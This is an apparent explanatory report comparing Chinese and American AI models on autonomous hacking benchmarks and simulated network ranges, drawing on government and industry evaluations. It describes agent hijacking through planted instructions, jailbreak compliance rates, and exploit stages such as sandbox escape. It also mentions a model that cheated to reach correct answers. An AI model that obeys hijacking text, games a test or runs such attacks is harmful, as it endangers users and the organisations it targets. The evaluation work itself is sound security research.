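# Chinese and Western frontier AI models compared on autonomous security tasks

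## What is being compared, and who tests it

Government testers in the United States and Britain measure how well Chinese and American AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attacks simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the US frontier in June. Neither model broke into the hardest of those networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two newer OpenAI models have broken into it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

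### Agents, and three abilities called hacking

A language model by itself only produces text, so it has to run as an agent to attack anything. Software called a scaffold passes the model's text to tools such as a command line, feeds their output back to the model, and repeats this until the model finishes or runs out of budget. Testers set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for an attack on a whole network.

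Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a fairly simple setup they used at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and used debugging tools where they helped. It then either reported finding nothing or produced a bug report and a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and worth attention.

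That exercise mostly tests the ability to find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. Building an exploit, a working input or program that takes advantage of the flaw, is a different and often harder task. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. Exploits also range in severity from crashing the target to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine.

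A model can be good at finding security flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 model, to write exploits for flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, a model from two months later, it produced 181 working exploits.

Other tests cover a whole attack, in which an agent starts with a foothold in a network and must move from machine to machine until it reaches a target. Testers measure this on a cyber range, a simulated network built by experts. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Much of the difficulty is sticking to a long plan. When a model stalls partway, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone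 whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the persistence to continue.

A single model's results can differ widely across these measures. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, never reached arbitrary code execution in 41 exploit-building tasks but completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. A claim that a Chinese model has or has not caught up "at hacking" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the three abilities the test covered.

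### The models

Most of the comparison is based on seventeen models from five companies. An open-weight model's parameters, the numerical values it learns in training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. A closed-weight model is available only through its developer's own service or approved partners. Some closed-weight models are also restricted, meaning the developer chooses which customers may use them.

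| Model | Developer | Country | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | US | May 2025 | Closed |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | US | August 2025 | Closed |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | August 2025 | Open |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China | November 2025 | Open |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | US | November 2025 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | US | February 2026 | Closed |
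| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | US | April 2026 | Restricted |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | US | April 2026 | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | April 2026 | Open |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | US | June 2026 | Restricted |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | June 2026 | Open |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | US | By July 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | July 2026 | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | August 2026 | Open |
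| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | US | By September 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | October 2026 | Open |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | US | November 2026 | Closed |

An open-weight model can have two release dates, one for access through the developer and one for the weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The planned interval for Kimi K3 was eleven days. Such intervals hardly affect a lag that testers measure in months, but the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what once the weights are released.

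Some of the Chinese models are also closely related. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a trained model, largely by rewarding it for completing tasks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. Both companies therefore released a successor within about three months without training a new model from scratch.

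In this field, "Western" means American, and the comparison includes no European models. In the summer of 2026, AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as candidates for the strongest open-weight model and compared them with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Chinese against American, or open against closed?

Every Chinese model in the table is open-weight, and every American one is closed. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test largely the same models, but AISI says it measures how far open models trail closed ones, while CAISI says it measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. The newsletter Interconnects, writing about Kimi K3's launch, described the gap as "either the open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese" one.

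The overlap comes from how the two industries do business. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. The leading American companies keep their weights private. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that the Chinese developers have a commercial motive, since letting other organisations host Kimi K3 allows its use to grow well beyond what Moonshot's own computing capacity could support and helps it compete with better-supplied US rivals.

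A closed Chinese frontier model or an open-weight American one would help separate the two explanations. The closest example in the government tests is gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that CAISI included in its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025. But OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5, was closed, so gpt-oss's results are weak evidence of what an American company could achieve if it released its strongest model with open weights.

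Openness may also affect the scores directly. Moonshot says it cut hacking-related data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the cut worked, K3.1 Pro is a weaker attacker than Moonshot could have made, and its score understates what Chinese developers can do. A closed developer has less reason to weaken a model this way because it can filter and monitor requests instead. Evaluators then ask for those filters to be turned off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical account of its hardest range, reports that the OpenAI models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The published comparison is therefore between the model Moonshot chose to release and a configuration of OpenAI's models that the public cannot use.

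### Who does the testing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It is the government's main contact with AI companies for testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China. The US has an obvious national interest in the results. AISI, a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023.

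The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and each has tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI agreed on short tasks, but on its cyber ranges it found GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5. The two institutes agree fairly closely, given that each used its own test suite, and the difference again depends on which ability is measured.

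Irregular, a private firm, runs its own benchmark, CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out attacks with several dependent stages. In October 2026 it published results for GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The firm used the officially released weights, so its results apply to the model anyone can download, not to a hosted version with extra filters. Developers also publish tests of their own models and occasionally of a competitor's.

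### Attacking and being attacked

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, included a test of agent hijacking, which measures vulnerability to attack rather than hacking skill. In a hijacking, an agent working on a user's task comes across malicious instructions, for instance in an email or a web page, and follows them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the US frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the test.

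This measures how well a model withstands attack. The same evaluation tested attacking skill separately and found a much smaller gap. The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three Chinese models. The two results are independent, since a model could be very good at attacking and still obey any instruction hidden in a web page. For a company that deploys such a model as an assistant, that obedience would be a greater danger than its attacking skill.

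CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request to get past a model's refusal training. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Resistance to jailbreaking affects who can misuse a model's skills, but it does not measure those skills. It also matters much less once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals.

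All of these figures describe models from 2025. They are no guide to how easily someone could hijack Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3.

### Why defenders care about the lag

The lag is the time between the release of a US model and the release of a Chinese model that matches its ability. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026 and said in December that it had broadly held.

AISI is interested in the number because it can help defenders prepare. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and, if necessary, withdraw the model. None of this is possible after an open-weight release, and copies can circulate on private machines indefinitely. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders can use the number to estimate how long they have before the same ability is available to everyone without controls. AISI calls this "advance notice".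 Defenders with access to the closed model can use it in the meantime to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic followed this reasoning with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme has since found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and without meaningful safeguards. By the company's own account, the head start lasted a little over four months.

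The value of such a head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix as well as how many they find, because another model could still find and exploit an unpatched flaw. When Carlini and colleagues announced Mythos Preview, after about a month of testing, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

The argument also depends on whether a model's weights are public, not on where it was made. An American open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5 would also have ended the notice period. If a Chinese developer kept its model private, there might be no notice at all, because outside testers could not download it. Chinese companies currently publish their weights, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects this to continue. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, quotes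 the centre's assessment that open-weight models will probably reach the December 2026 closed-weight frontier during 2027.

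## Tests of single skills: finding and exploiting software flaws

The simplest way to test an agent's hacking ability is to give it one self-contained problem, such as a faulty program, and check whether it reaches a predefined result. Chinese models come closest to American ones on the easier tests of this kind and fall furthest behind when they have to turn a flaw in well-defended software into a complete exploit.

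### Cybench and CVE-Bench

In 2025 CAISI used two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. These are self-contained hacking puzzles that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. CVE-Bench uses 40 web applications with known flaws, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The agent must achieve any one of eight results, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges. Each task in both benchmarks is pass or fail, and the score is the percentage of tasks the model solves.

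CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published these scores for seven models the following month:

| Model | Country | Cybench (%) | CVE-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss | US | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 35.5 | 36.0 |
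| DeepSeek R1 | China | 16.7 | 26.7 |

On Cybench, GPT-5 leads Opus 4, the other closed American model, by almost 27 points, while Opus 4 leads Kimi K2 Thinking by only 7, or about three of the test's 40 tasks. Whether China seems to have nearly caught up therefore depends on which American model Kimi is compared with. The ranking is different on CVE-Bench, where GPT-5 and Opus 4 are about a point apart and Kimi trails both by at least 15.

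Neither country had a clear lead among open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking by almost 10 points on Cybench but lost to it by 8 on CVE-Bench.

Neither benchmark is much use for comparing the best models of 2026. Epoch AI considers Cybench essentially saturated since Mythos Preview, meaning the strongest models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. CAISI still includes old results from both benchmarks in its long-run trend line, but it now uses harder tests for new models.

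### Tasks graded by human experience

AISI sorts its short tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time:

| Level | Typical human solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

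The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking web applications, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). Each model gets five attempts at every task, and AISI reports the average success rate.

In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched the American models at all four levels of difficulty, so it did not match their average by doing well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones. But the expert level has only eight tasks, so solving one more or one fewer changes the score at that level by 12.5 points. AISI also ran its full suite of 96 tasks with a larger token budget, and each Chinese model still matched the same American ones.

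By then, Opus 4.6 was no longer at the American frontier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared in April and showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever measured. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

The Chinese models cost less for the same work. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices. A lower price lets an attacker try more targets or make more attempts, but it does not help with a task that the model cannot do at all.

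### Finding a flaw, or confirming one

CyberGym, the benchmark that developers cite most often for vulnerability discovery, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities. For each one, the agent gets the code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The description tells the agent what to look for, so the task is closer to confirming a reported flaw than to discovering an unknown one.

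The Chinese models have caught up here. GLM-5.3 leads with 84.5% in Z.ai's own results, published on the model page *GLM-5.3* (2026). Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release model of the same class as Mythos 5, scored 83.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 83.3%, Kimi K3 80.0% and GLM-5.2 77.2%.

The scores are so close partly because they are near the highest the test allows. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, which would cap scores at about 95%, and it suspects that the real cap is lower. The instructions are also not very clear that the agent must use the described flaw and no other. According to Anthropic, frontier models crash the program in some way more than 95% of the time. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by about 6 points on CyberGym but by about 52 on ExploitBench, the hardest of the exploit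 tests, so models with similar CyberGym scores can differ widely in the rest of an attack.

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws from source code alone. Indirect evidence suggests that weaker models trail by less at finding flaws than at building exploits. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already narrowed down where to look. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Neither case compares Chinese and American models directly.

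### The ExploitBench ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests what an agent can do after it has triggered a flaw, which CyberGym does not cover. It uses 41 flaws, all reported since the start of 2024, in V8, Chrome's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine. V8 is a hard target because Google has surrounded it with several layers of defence. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw like these, even after a fix is out.

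The agent receives the source code of the vulnerable version, compiled copies of the program, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working example of an attack. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call, to get as far as it can. V8's normal defences stay on. The most important is a sandbox, a walled-off region of memory meant to contain the damage when something goes wrong inside the engine.

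Lee and Brumley divide the way to a full exploit into 16 milestones in five stages:

| Stage | Milestones | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Its input makes V8 run the code that the patch changed |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | The vulnerable version crashes or misbehaves and the repaired one does not |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 4 | It can read and change data within the walled-off region |
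| Get outside the sandbox | 5 | It can locate, read and change memory in the rest of the program |
| Take control | 2 | It can redirect the program and finally achieve arbitrary code execution |

A program, rather than a human or language model, grades the exploits. At the third and fourth stages, it generates random challenges, checks whether the agent's exploit solves them, and repeats the check with new ones. In any benchmark of public flaws, models may have seen the attacks in their training data. The repeated checks protect against this because an exploit with memory addresses copied from a published account fails when the addresses change. In the standard runs, none of the 429 exploits that agents submitted with hard-coded addresses earned credit. Models could still benefit from having learned the general techniques, as a human specialist would.

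Lee and Brumley tested nine models, three of them Chinese, in May 2026. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage on in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Reach | Trigger | Inside sandbox | Outside sandbox | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (US) | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
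| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (US) | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (US) | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| GLM 5.1 (China) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (China) | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (US) | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

The step in the first column is nearly trivial, since the patch shows the agent where the flaw is. The models differ in how far they get after that. The three Chinese models and Haiku could often trigger a flaw but rarely gained any control from it. The larger American models on general release gained some control inside the sandbox but could not escape it. GPT-5.5 escaped on two flaws, and on one of them it reached code execution when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents. Only the restricted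 Mythos Preview regularly built complete exploits.

Some of this gap follows price as well as country. None of the Chinese models cost more than $7 a run, and Haiku, the one American model that was equally cheap, did no better than MiniMax. More turns might not have helped the cheaper models much, because Lee and Brumley found that models stalled at widely varying points before the turn limit. Mythos Preview's successful runs typically finished between turn 110 and turn 200.

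Results also depended heavily on the type of flaw. The general-release models made most of their progress on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, where the relevant code is fairly compact. They made much less progress on flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, because exploiting those requires reasoning about several processing steps and their timing. Mythos Preview built full exploits for both types.

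Even the highest level requires less than a usable weapon would. Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the browser, evade security software, or maintain access to a machine afterwards.

### Why a score and a count give different gaps

Two months later, UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on the same 41 flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. K3 reached code execution on none of the flaws, while the institutes reported that the leading US models did so on an average of 20.

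K3 scored 32%, a bit over two-fifths of the American level, but produced no full exploits. The score is the share of milestones a model reaches, not the share of flaws it can exploit. Nine of the 16 milestones come before an agent gets out of the sandbox. On a flaw to which all 16 apply, a model could reach those nine, score 56%, and still be unable to take over the program.

A full exploit raises the score a great deal, because in Epoch AI's version of the scoring, an agent that reaches code execution gets credit for all 16 milestones. If the institutes scored their runs the same way, 20 full exploits alone would be worth 49 points, and the US models would have needed an average of about 54% on the other 21 flaws to reach 76%. On that rough calculation, the US models were also well ahead of K3 on flaws they could not fully exploit.

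The count of full exploits is the right measure for a company that wants to know whether someone could use K3 to attack a fully defended browser engine through one of these flaws. It is a poor measure of progress, though, because a model can improve for a long time before it completes its first exploit. In the May results, neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor MiniMax M2.7 completed a full exploit in the standard runs. Gemini had gained control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws and MiniMax on none, a difference that only partial credit captures.

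### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, combines ExploitBench with CTF-Archive, CAISI's own collection of difficult capture-the-flag tasks. It drew 285 challenges from a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. The score is again the percentage of tasks solved. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, and CAISI reported these results:

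| Model | CTF-Archive (%) | ExploitBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 (estimate) | Not tested |

The standard errors are about 3 points on CTF-Archive and 1 point on ExploitBench. CAISI estimated the DeepSeek figure from a subset of the tasks.

GLM-5.2 came closer to the scores of Anthropic's models on the puzzles than on the exploits. It had 81% of Opus 4.8's score on CTF-Archive but 56% on ExploitBench, and 60% and 37% of Mythos Preview's scores on the same tests. It had a little over half of GPT-5.5's score on both tests, as GPT-5.5 was unusually strong on puzzles. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed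 American models.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in this report to 24.4% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. That 3-point rise is more than three times the standard error CAISI had published, so the published error does not cover all the variation between rounds of testing. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is still well above that rise.

The American score used for comparison rose much more in those two weeks, from Mythos Preview's 57.2% to an average of 76.2%. Newer models probably explain the rise, since Z.ai's table lists 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

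### GLM-5.3 and full exploits

Z.ai published no cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2, but it published several for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score and well above Kimi K3's, but more than 20 points behind the two leading American models. It is unclear which Anthropic model scored 78.0% on the benchmark, because Z.ai's table lists that score for Fable 5 and the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it for Mythos 5.

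Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 itself, inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and counted a milestone if the model reached it in any of three runs, which gives a higher score than averaging the runs would. The scores it lists for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are identical to those from the government assessment, so Z.ai probably copied them rather than testing those models again. The size of the improvement over GLM-5.2 is therefore somewhat uncertain. A model could score up to 56% without leaving the sandbox, so GLM-5.3's 54.4% is not enough to tell whether it can build complete exploits for V8.

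ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, counts only complete exploits. Its 898 flaws come from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. An agent must achieve code execution and use it to read a secret string. A language model then checks that the agent exploited the intended flaw. Standard defences are off by default, which makes the task easier than ExploitBench's. However, only some of the flaws can lead to code execution; the benchmark's developers told Epoch AI they estimate that 60 to 70% can.

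Z.ai used 869 of these tasks. With a six-hour limit, it reports 293 working exploits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 247 for Fable 5, 130 for GLM-5.3, 120 for Opus 4.8, 70 for Kimi K3 and 39 for GLM-5.2. K3's result shows that it can write exploits that take over a program, although it scored zero on ExploitBench, where the target was V8 with the sandbox switched on. GLM-5.3 built fewer than half as many exploits as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored slightly higher than Sol on CyberGym.

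Z.ai's own assessment fits these numbers. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company acknowledged GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

*ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported 157 working exploits for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 falls between them, though the settings differed.

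### DeepSeek's newer models

The highest Chinese ExploitGym result in this report comes from a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that MopMonk AI, a Chinese security team, trained further on security work. The model, released on 27 November 2026, built 211 working exploits, a success rate of 24.3%, according to 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026). That was almost 60% more than the original DeepSeek model, which implies about 130 for the original, close to GLM-5.3's total. OpenAI's specialised model from the same month, GPT-6 Cyber, succeeded about twice as often as MopMonk AI's, at 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

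DeepSeek has done better in smaller commercial tests. The security company Enclave gave V4.1 Flash 11 vulnerable targets and four repaired ones. The model gained code execution on all 11 vulnerable targets and none of the repaired ones, and the successful runs cost $4.65 in total. Tsarimi (2026) reviewed the commands and reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* that six of the attacks followed the route Enclave intended and five took another. Any working route would serve an attacker, but the difference matters for test design because the five unexpected routes may have been easier than the planned ones. A perfect score also leaves no room to show that another model is stronger.

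In November, the evaluation company Vals also placed a DeepSeek model only slightly behind Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI cyber model, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). But Vals tested attacks on computer networks, so its result does not contradict the larger gap in building exploits.

AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated networks, and Moonshot has run an exploit test in-house. Neither result shows whether K3.1 Pro can reach code execution on the 41 V8 flaws where K3 never did.

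## Attacks on simulated company networks

To steal data from a company's network, an agent has to exploit vulnerable programs, find out which machines are there, obtain passwords, and move from one machine to the next while keeping track of what it has learned. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do all of this in one attempt. In July 2026 the Chinese models were well behind the best American ones on these tests, but by December Kimi K3.1 Pro had closed part of the gap.

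### How a range works

The experts who build a range usually plant a chain of weaknesses that leads from the agent's starting point to its target. On AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the company network and must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database.

The route has 32 steps across four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the agent first surveys the network and exploits web applications, then steals login details and uses them to move between machines. Later it has to reverse-engineer software, exploit a command-and-control system (one that sends orders to other machines), and compromise the pipeline that automatically builds and delivers the company's software. Finally, it steals the data. The steps are largely sequential, so an agent that fails at one usually cannot skip ahead.

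The 32 steps form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The paper's scaffold gives the agent Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with common hacking programs. The record of an attempt can reach 100 million tokens, more than the model can read at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier parts as it goes.

The token budget affects how far a model gets. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A model might therefore have got further on a range with a larger budget.

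Models don't act the same way every time, so AISI normally gives each one ten attempts. It reports the average step the model reached and the number of attempts in which it completed the whole attack. The average is more useful for weaker models, because it separates a model that stops at step 5 from one that stops at step 20 when neither finishes. The number of completed attacks matters more to a company that wants to know whether someone could use the model to steal its data.

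The average counts every step equally, even though later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. Moving from step 25 to step 30 is a bigger achievement than moving from step 5 to step 10, but both add five to the score.

### Results on The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI later received a newer version, which completed the range in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI pointed out that a developer can make a model noticeably better at attacking networks without releasing it under a new name.

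As of July, Chinese models were far behind the strongest US models. According to UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. The most capable US models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it once.

K3's average somewhat overstates how far it usually got, because one of its ten runs completed all 32 steps. The other nine stopped at around step 15 on average. Assuming the US models' averages and completions come from the same runs, the same calculation puts their failed attempts at about step 20 to 23, so they typically got further than K3 even when they failed.

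UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's single success that it can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four publicly released closed-weight models had already completed the range by then, and K3 was much less reliable than they were.

The results for the other two Chinese models show why AISI tests whole attacks as well as short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model that was never at the frontier of hacking ability. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. It finished level with Opus 4.5 overall.

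AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges. But it treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it had only a few ranges, compared with 70 short tasks. A model that is bad at one step on a range can also lose credit for everything after it.

### Why models stall

GLM-5.2 could have stalled from too little hacking skill or too little persistence, two causes that AISI cannot tell apart. A model that lacks persistence might forget a password it found hours earlier or keep retrying an approach that has already failed. To distinguish the two causes, evaluators could start a fresh agent at step 12 and give it everything it needs from the earlier steps. If the fresh agent succeeded, GLM-5.2 probably stalled because of poor planning or memory.

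*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the firm Irregular, reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks, including browser exploitation and attacks on cryptography. K3 was also better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of an attack and recovering from failed approaches. Irregular thinks the remaining gap between K3 and the best closed models has less to do with basic security knowledge than with working reliably and efficiently over long periods.

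That cannot be the whole explanation, because K3 also failed to build any complete exploits on ExploitBench, where the agent works on one flaw at a time. On The Last Ones, the steps become more specialised and require longer sequences of actions at the same time, so a model that stops halfway has usually met both difficulties.

### The Doing Life ranges

The strongest models were completing The Last Ones in most of their attempts, so AISI needed harder tests and built several new ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In December it published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three of them.

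*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent setup with Kali Linux tools and had no internet access. Each could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit for The Last Ones. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

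Doing Life is a small company network that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software. The designers switched off weaker login methods, and the machines sign their network traffic cryptographically, which makes it harder for an attacker to alter messages or impersonate another machine. The agent starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step route.

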